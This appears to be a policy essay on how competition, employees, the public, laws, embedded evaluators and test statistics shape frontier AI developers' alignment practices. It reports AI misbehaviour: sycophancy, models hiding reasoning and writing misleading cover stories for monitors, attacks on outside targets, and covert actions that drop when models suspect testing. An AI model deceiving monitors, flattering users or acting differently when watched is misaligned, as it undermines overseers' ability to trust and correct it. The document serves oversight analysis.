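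Disagreement among experts gives companies a lot of freedom. A company that wants to move quickly can find respected scientists who think the danger is overstated, and one that wants to keep its current methods can cite evidence that they work. Companies can do this honestly. People who consider frontier AI too dangerous to build are less likely to take a job building it, so a company's own experts may be more optimistic than the field as a whole. In a survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI. Who chooses to work at firms could explain this, but firms' researchers might also know more or be influenced by their employers' interests. Most respondents worked in universities, so the survey provides little evidence about the people who choose techniques at frontier developers.

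Some worried experts work at these companies. Hubinger first wrote his warning for colleagues at Anthropic, and several senior researchers there discussed it with him. Disagreement can also lead a company to use more techniques, since using several is a sensible precaution when nobody knows which will work. This helps less if, as *Returning to ARC* suggests, many of them would fail at about the same point.

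### The unilateralist's curse

When several developers can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic one decides whether it happens. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It can occur even if every developer is honest and well-intentioned.

Suppose a certain training run would do more harm than good. Five developers assess it separately, and each wrongly judges it safe with probability 0.2. All five hold back with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore

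1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

If each developer independently had a 0.2 probability of error, the probability that at least one of ten would err would be about 0.89. To bring this risk for five developers back down to 0.2, each would have to reduce its own probability of error to about 0.044.

The calculation assumes that developers judge independently, but they read the same research and hire from the same small group of people, so they may make the same mistake. Each developer's probability of error is 0.2 in every row of the table. In the middle row, there is a 50% chance that all five share one judgement, and otherwise they judge independently.

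| Relation between judgements | At least one goes ahead | A majority judges it safe | All five judge it safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 67% | 6% | 0.03% |
| Shared half the time | 44% | 13% | 10% |
| Always shared | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Correlation between the five developers' judgments makes it less likely that any of them takes the harmful step, but more likely that all five are wrong at once, with no dissenting developer to warn the others.

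Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the judgement of the group. One way is to go ahead only if a majority agrees, which reduces the risk from 67% to 6% when judgements are independent but doesn't help when everyone shares the same error. A developer could also treat its rivals' restraint as evidence that its own assessment is too optimistic, though a rival might hold back only because it lacks the money or computing power.

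Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem. If each developer had a 20% chance of wrongly judging a beneficial step unsafe, at least one would block it 67% of the time. This matters to people who, like Amodei, think delay also causes serious harm.

Competition makes the curse worse in two ways. A developer that expects to profit from a step may be more likely to misjudge it as safe. If each of the five has a 0.3 chance of making that error, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to 83%. Once one developer has gone ahead, the others may follow even if they still think the step is dangerous, because holding back would no longer prevent the harm and would leave them behind their competitors.

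## What do the public, employees and customers change?

Customers, employees and the public can penalize a developer for taking a risky step, even if its rivals have already taken it. In Shlegeris's terms, they supply some of the pressure that has to outweigh a technique's inconvenience. But they know different things. Customers see how released models behave. Employees also see unreleased models and how the company handles them. Most other people know only what companies, researchers and journalists tell them.

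### Customers

On 25 April 2025 (Georgetown Law, *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*), OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised almost any idea and sometimes supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Many users complained, and OpenAI restored an earlier version within four days.

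OpenAI announced the withdrawal in its statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It had wanted to make the model's personality feel more intuitive. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to teach its models how to apply the Model Spec, and it admitted that this time it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Customers had therefore probably helped to cause the flattery they complained about. People tend to like a flattering answer when they get it, and if they rate it highly, preference training produces more flattery. Across many conversations, they can more easily see that the model would have praised anything.

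The clearest case of customers changing an alignment technique is OpenAI's response to GPT-4o's sycophancy, which revised both its preference training and its tests. OpenAI said it was changing how it collects and uses feedback, to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI concluded in May that it should test for personality faults as it would for any safety risk.

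Flattery is unusually easy for customers to punish because anyone can recognise it, and this model flattered people in ordinary conversations. A model that behaves well only when there are signs that it is being watched would give them much less to complain about. Suppose it does something harmful in 1 of every 100,000 tasks. A customer who gives it 1,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of encountering the problem, and may not notice it. For example, a program that the model writes with a deliberate security flaw can still do everything the customer asked for. Trying the model before buying it might not help, because the model could behave as it does in tests.

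The developer is in a better position to detect harmful behavior. If the same model handles 10 million tasks a day, it would do something harmful about 100 times a day, and a good monitor could catch some of those cases. But customers would only find out if the developer told them.

A company that listens only to customer complaints may make its model less cautious than it should be, because customers notice unnecessary refusals at once.

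### Employees

Employees can object to a model before anyone outside has used it. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in some internal tests. They also said some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the monitors.

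Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also discussed keeping the most capable models for internal use. That would protect the public from misuse, but customers would no longer act as a check. A misaligned model can still do serious damage inside the company.

Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training, and cited a delay in pretraining to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

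Anonymous sources can't show how many employees share these doubts, and some of the people Mills spoke to worked elsewhere. But the poor monitorability results that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra support part of the account.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so this was more a joint request to the government than a protest against management. It did not ask any company to slow down on its own or to use a particular alignment technique. One signatory, John Schulman, added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

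The letter may still have influenced what companies did next. Two months later Amodei published an essay on pacing and committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. But he had signed the letter, so he may have planned to do this anyway.

### Resignations and dismissals

Employees can also leave, as several of OpenAI's safety leaders have. Miao Zheng's *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (2026), a Chinese news analysis, reports that OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had helped lead it, left for Anthropic that year and said OpenAI had neglected safety in favour of its products.

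Joshua Achiam led a successor team from September 2024 until OpenAI disbanded it too, in February 2026. He and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, both left in July. Miao counts Heidecke as the sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years, but reports no reason for either July departure.

OpenAI then put its safety staff under Mia Glaese, its vice-president for research and safety. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said this would involve them earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and releases. He acknowledged that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. The change could give safety staff more influence or make them less independent of the people whose work they check.

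David Robinson, a member of OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, quote his essay about the decision. He thought OpenAI was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted frontier developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake doesn't lead to disaster.

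The public can learn something new from a resignation, but the company also loses a critic. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has urged AI workers who prioritise safety to leave frontier companies. If many follow his advice, the people left to choose the alignment techniques may be those least worried about safety.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had all worked on alignment or safety cases. OpenAI said that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

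*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, gave their side. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which he said senior colleagues supported. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access she had already asked OpenAI to remove, and reported it within minutes.

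Outsiders can't judge the dispute without seeing OpenAI's evidence. But even if OpenAI was right, it explained so little that other employees may not know which contacts with outside experts could get them fired. The three researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Such fear would weaken one of the few ways outsiders can learn about problems with unreleased models.

The letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to host outside evaluators, and by mid-November OpenAI had agreements with four organisations. It also urged frontier companies to avoid making their models harder to monitor while they still rely on monitoring for safety. That month OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which in some tests was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The letter probably affected neither outcome much. OpenAI had promised to host evaluators before the dismissals, and it may have finished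 much of the new model's training by then. Still, OpenAI did what the researchers asked on outside access, where others could easily see if it broke its promise, but not on keeping its models easy to monitor.

### The public

Two open letters organised by the Future of Life Institute asked for much more than the employees did. The first, in March 2023, called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It got tens of thousands of signatures, but no leading developer announced such a pause. The second, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. A year later, Hashim and Irwin described a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence as a radical proposal that was gaining support.

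Opinion polls show widespread worry. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of Americans and found more negative than positive views of AI in each. The table combines one of these with results from Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and two 2026 articles by Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* and *Was this the AI election?*

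| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | Whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI | 52% "more concerned than excited", 9% the reverse, 37% in the middle |
| AP-NORC | The speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | A potential threat from AI to human survival | 73% concerned |
| Politico | The risk that AI "will destroy humanity" | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
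| Reuters/Ipsos | The most important problem facing the US | 3% chose AI |
| *New York Times*/Siena | The most important issue for people's vote, with a free choice of answer | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |

The results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Someone can be concerned about a threat and still think it unlikely, so Quinnipiac's 73% does not mean that most people expect a catastrophe. Many people who chose Pew's middle answer might otherwise have picked a side. Most voters are worried about AI, but few rank it above every other issue.

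Voters in both parties share some of this worry. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, and 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not end it.

These questions give developers almost no guidance on alignment techniques. A person can reasonably want AI to stay under human control without a view on whether a company should score a model's chain of thought.

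### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and AI was a newly prominent issue. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, lists the main concerns as job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Some campaigns also raised the dangers of advanced AI. One advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

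Few people seem to have voted mainly on AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI was decisive only in some local races and ballot measures. But a small group can matter if its members care enough about an issue to vote on it. Brad Carson, who leads a network of pro-safety campaign groups, explained his strategy this way.

The most direct effect was on data centres. Voters passed more than 30 local and state measures to restrict them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities opposed building them nearby. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity. Less computing power could slow the training of new models, but it could also leave developers with less capacity for monitoring and safety research.

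The elections also weakened the industry's political position. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By October 2026 it was reporting no new donations for the previous quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It then lost its only competitive race on election night, while pro-safety groups did well. Hashim now expects Congress to pass stronger AI laws, though President Trump would still have to sign them. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to question companies about how they test models before release and monitor them afterwards.

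### Are the companies' warnings self-serving?

Companies that warn about AI may also profit from the rules they propose. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's worries are probably genuine, but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. For example, if the government required every developer to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses, Anthropic's rivals would have more to change. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that large American developers are warning of risks just as cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download are eroding their commercial advantage.

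Other critics think the companies' actions don't match their warnings. Senator Elizabeth Warren noted that Anthropic was describing possible catastrophes while it prepared the largest stock market launch in history. This is almost the opposite of the complaint that companies exaggerate the danger to win favourable rules. If they are exaggerating, their precautions may be better than their warnings suggest, but if the danger is real, they should be doing much more.

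Anthropic said in its statement to Mills that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The pretraining delay is only weak evidence that it would, since the delay may have cost the company little.

A company's motives don't determine whether its warnings are true. The Hugging Face attack happened whether or not stricter rules would help OpenAI, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which sells no models, has also found serious misbehaviour. The public seems willing to believe the companies' warnings. In one poll cited in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, 60% of voters thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.

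Motives matter more when a company recommends a remedy. A developer has good reasons to prefer evaluators it invites over inspectors it can't refuse, or a shared limit over legal liability for harm. Karpf argues that supervisors can work inside banks only because the government requires it. He also expects many embedded evaluators to eventually apply for better-paid jobs at the companies they assess.

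### Does public debate change alignment techniques?

So far, public debate has probably affected disclosure, release dates and law more than the choice of alignment technique. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a report or delayed a product, but they usually can't tell whether it has changed a reward model or accidentally trained on chains of thought. This gives them little basis for rewarding or punishing how a company trains its models. The GPT-4o case was different because the training fault was visible in the product.

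Disclosure can still change techniques indirectly, as when OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to build its classifier for escape attempts. Most customers and voters would never have thought to ask for it. Public pressure for more disclosure may therefore improve alignment more than demands for specific techniques, as long as companies report their failures in enough detail for others to learn from them.

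## What do laws and outside inspectors require?

Public pressure has mostly led frontier developers to disclose more, and the law has a similar effect. As of December 2026, none of the main laws and agreements requires a particular alignment technique. Most require a company to write its own safety rules and follow them.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 | Does it require an alignment technique? |
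|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the safety and security chapter of its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market; the code binds only companies that sign it | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | No, but safeguards must be "appropriate" and tests "state of the art" |
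| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 | No, only published rules that the company follows |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No, only published rules that the company follows |
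| China's measures on generative AI | Companies offering such services to the public in mainland China | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | In force since August 2023 | No, but they mention retraining as a remedy |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The six companies that signed | None | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | No, only monitoring of alignment |

### The European Union

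The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. A company that doesn't sign the code has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

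Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and, before releasing a model, sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer always has to consider the risk of loss of control. The report also has to include the developer's behaviour specification, but the chapter does not cover how to train a model to follow it.

The chapter lists alignment techniques as examples of possible safeguards. They include training a model to refuse some requests, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and removing training data that might make its chain of thought unfaithful. The list also includes techniques that give strong numerical guarantees about a model's behaviour. A company can choose others, as long as its safeguards are appropriate to the risk.

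The chapter is stricter about testing. Evaluations have to be at least "state of the art", which means at the forefront of research, governance and technology. This goes beyond best practice, meaning the methods that developers of such models generally accept as the most effective at the time. A company therefore can't defend an outdated test by saying that its rivals use it too. The standard also rises as research improves, without anyone having to amend the text. But regulators have to decide which methods are at the forefront, and that is difficult when experts disagree about how to measure alignment.

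### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors and manages the risk that a model it uses internally will escape oversight. The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use.

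Developers normally have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". One kind is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Most of the other kinds involve death or injury, so the law might not require developers to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

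The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. New York still gives companies less time to report an incident, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days.

A law that enforces a company's own promises can discourage it from making precise ones. If a framework says that the company "may consider" a safeguard, the company can comply without using it. The company can also change its framework, although California requires it to publish the new version and explain any important change within 30 days. California's fines are also small. Its maximum for one violation is $1 million, while the EU's maximum for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue is $1.5 billion.

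Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, supports these state laws but argues that transparency is no longer enough because AI is advancing so quickly.

### China

China's measures focus on what a model tells the public. Providers have to keep illegal content, which includes some political content, out of the model's answers. If they find such content, they have to stop it, report it and fix the cause by retraining the model or by other means. If people label training data, the provider has to write clear instructions for them, train them and check samples of their work. These labeling rules cover part of preference training, but they don't require a company to use preference training.

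A national technical standard adds numerical targets. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The second limit discourages companies from making a model refuse everything. But a model that passes could still break into a computer system to complete a task. China's government has also published a safety framework that discusses loss of control, but it is not binding.

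### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that it asks for:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from accessing computer systems in unintended ways.
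- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The Accord covers training as well as released models, but lets each company decide what counts as alignment and how to achieve it. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In June, he had taken a similar approach to testing before release by signing an order that created a voluntary government review of frontier models, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

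Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects that companies can still set the scope of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*). But the Accord makes it easier to notice when a company has no outside evaluator. It also anticipates that governments might eventually make its measures law.

### Should a law name techniques?

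The main argument against naming specific techniques in a law is that the law would soon be out of date. For example, a law passed in 2025 could have required companies to spend money on chain-of-thought monitoring just as it was becoming less useful, and given them no reason to develop a replacement.

A badly chosen rule could make models more dangerous. For example, requiring developers to penalise any reasoning about cheating could teach models to hide their intentions.

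General duties avoid these problems but leave the choice of technique to the company, which pays for it and may lose ground to its rivals. A regulator also finds it much harder to prove that a safeguard was not "appropriate" than to show that a required monitor was switched off. Some narrow practices might be specific enough to enforce and unlikely to go out of date soon. For example, a law could require developers to monitor agents with access to sensitive systems, but let them choose whether to monitor the agents' reasoning, actions or internal activity.

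AI regulators could also copy pollution law. The EU bases emission limits for large industrial plants on the "best available techniques", which officials, industry and environmental groups review. Operators can choose how to meet the limits. AI regulators would need a reliable measure of alignment to set a similar limit, but a model that detects a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use. They would also have to review techniques much more often than the EU, which aims to do so about every eight years.

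### What liability adds

A company can be liable for negligence if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. This can create pressure to use a technique that no statute mentions. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. With *B* for the cost, *P* for the reduction in the probability of an accident and *L* for the loss if it happens, leaving out the precaution is negligent if

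*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a monitor costs $10 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. It prevents an expected loss of $20 million a year, so a careful company would use it. If it reduced the chance to only 2.5%, the benefit would be $5 million a year, and the company could reasonably do without it.

Following industry practice is not always a legal defence. In 1932, an appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because they had not supplied radios, which would have let the crews hear the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A court could apply the same reasoning to an alignment technique that all frontier developers had neglected.

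However, the injured person has to show that the missing technique would probably have prevented the harm. That is hard for a closed model, especially when researchers disagree about what works. The threat of a lawsuit also deters a company less when the possible damage far exceeds what it could pay. And a company might avoid measuring a problem if the results could be used against it in court, which would weaken the disclosure that other laws try to encourage.

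New EU rules make manufacturers liable for defects that injure people, even if nobody was negligent. The rules treat software as a product and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can generally defend itself by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The limits of current knowledge can therefore protect a company under these rules, whereas under the code of practice the state of the art raises the standard it has to meet.

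Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. He also thinks liability is not enough without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees on both points and says liability alone does not give companies the right incentives.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could tell regulators and courts much more about what a company does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The six team members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to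 publish.

OpenAI's November agreements with four organisations are narrower, but most deal more directly with alignment.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up its research | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can redact but not veto them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control, whether training encourages this, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Two public reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
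| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitors also planned | Independent; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Independent, with the same limits |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

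Before these agreements, the companies and evaluators had argued about what evaluators could publish. Amodei promised that they could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies then sought significant control over publication. The companies worried that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. This is hard to resolve because the same information can be commercially valuable and important for judging a model's risk.

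In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement about evidence they can't see.

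The evaluators can also disagree publicly with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. The public could not have learned this from Anthropic's report alone.

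Apollo has negotiated a similar right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

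Critics think OpenAI has not given evaluators the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with employees help evaluators find problems they would otherwise miss. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

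None of these evaluators can order a company to adopt a technique or stop a release. The company also chooses which organisations to invite. Inspectors appointed under a law could have more power, but they would need the same technical skill and access to be useful.

### What an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose a more systematic approach, in which auditors would check whether a company's safety claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The comparison with best practice could show that a company had neglected a good alignment technique, even one it had never promised to use.

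They call their four levels of confidence AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What it involves | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses particular systems | Already possible; recommended as a minimum for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Uses more non-public information, depends less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
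| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and examines more of the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out that the company has deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

METR's access at Anthropic meets much of what AAL-2 requires, whereas each of OpenAI's agreements covers too little for an assessment of the whole company. Even AAL-4 would show only that a company had honestly reported its methods and test results. These could still be inadequate, so AAL-4 would not guarantee that a model was aligned.

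Brundage and colleagues also want rules that make auditors more independent. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the companies they assess and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would supervise them and could withdraw their accreditation. The public might receive a redacted report, while the company's board received the full version. In some cases regulators would receive the full version too, so they could check the evidence behind redacted conclusions. Conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed, because a new model or a different monitor can make even a recent audit misleading.

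### What Congress might require

In November 2026, Amodei proposed federal legislation based on five principles:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. They would have to carry out testing and auditing.
3. They would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more powerful successors on their own.
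5. Governments and companies would control how fast the most capable AI advances.

The first three would legally require practices that Anthropic already follows. None of the five specifies how to train a model, so developers would still choose their own alignment techniques. But the limits on speed could affect that choice, because a company that can't use the time to get ahead of its rivals gives up less by spending it on alignment.

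Congress would also have to decide whether a federal law should replace state laws (preemption). Supporters of preemption argue that companies should not have to follow up to fifty different sets of rules. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Trump later ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that he considered too burdensome. State rules on frontier safety do not yet conflict much, because New York amended its law to resemble California's.

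Anthropic has become more favourable to state regulation. In June it was willing to let Congress replace state laws on frontier safety if the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal. Amodei now says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier AI, but would let Congress override the states on more ordinary matters such as deepfakes and child safety. Anthropic's June proposal would have left child safety to the states.

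The outcome matters for alignment because AI can change faster than Congress can amend a law. If a federal law required only published safety rules and barred states from requiring more, a state could not respond when researchers found a better technique or an existing one stopped working. A company that wanted to sell the same model everywhere might have to meet the strictest state's requirements if states could add their own.

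## How much assurance can tests and safety cases give?

Regulators, courts and inspectors need evidence about how a model behaves, and most of it comes from tests. A model that passes every test might still fail in use, but statistical methods can give an upper limit on its likely failure rate if the tests are a fair sample of its work and it behaves the same way in tests as in use. Both conditions are doubtful for frontier models, so developers have started to combine test results with other evidence in safety cases.

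### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails each task independently with an unknown probability *p*. It then passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

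*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a model that does a million tasks a day.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The developer would need about 1.1 billion tests without a failure to bound the failure rate at one a year. The true rate may be far below that bound, but the absence of failures in testing can't show that it is.

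The upper bound rises with each failure, to about 4.7/*n* after one and about 6.3/*n* after two. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of the 500 runs with clearer instructions, a rate of 0.4%, but the upper bound is about 1.3%.

The rule also applies only if the tests are independent, and test designers often write many variations on a few scenarios. If 3,000 tests consist of 100 versions of each of 30 scenarios, and a model handles all versions of a scenario alike, the set counts as only 30 tests. The bound is then about 1 in 10.

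Tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose they represent 99.9% of users' requests, and the other 0.1% are unlike anything the developer tried. The model might fail on every request in that 0.1%, adding 1 in 1,000 to its overall failure rate. The developer would never discover this by running more tests of the same kind.

### Training against deception

Evaluation awareness undermines the other condition, that a model behaves the same when tested. If a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and always behaves well in those, only *n*(1 − *a*) of them provide any information, and the bound rises to

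3 / (*n*(1 − *a*)).

The upper bound on a model's failure rate doubles if the model recognises half of its tests, and rises 100-fold if it recognises 99% of them. In the second case, 3,000 tests without a failure would give only as much assurance as 30.

OpenAI and Apollo Research ran into this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025). They wanted to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They wrote a short set of principles that prohibited covert action and strategic deception, and told the model to raise any conflict between the principles with a person. They then used deliberative alignment to train OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about these principles before acting.

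"Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" reports tests of o3 and o4-mini in more than 180 environments, chosen to be unlike those used in the anti-scheming training. After that training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Further searching still found some misconduct.

The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Schoen and colleagues altered the models' written reasoning to make them more or less convinced that they were being tested. Models took fewer covert actions when they thought they were in a test than when they didn't, so this awareness affected the results. The experiment could not determine how much of the fall in covert actions it caused, but Schoen and colleagues concluded that they could not rule out that it explained at least part.

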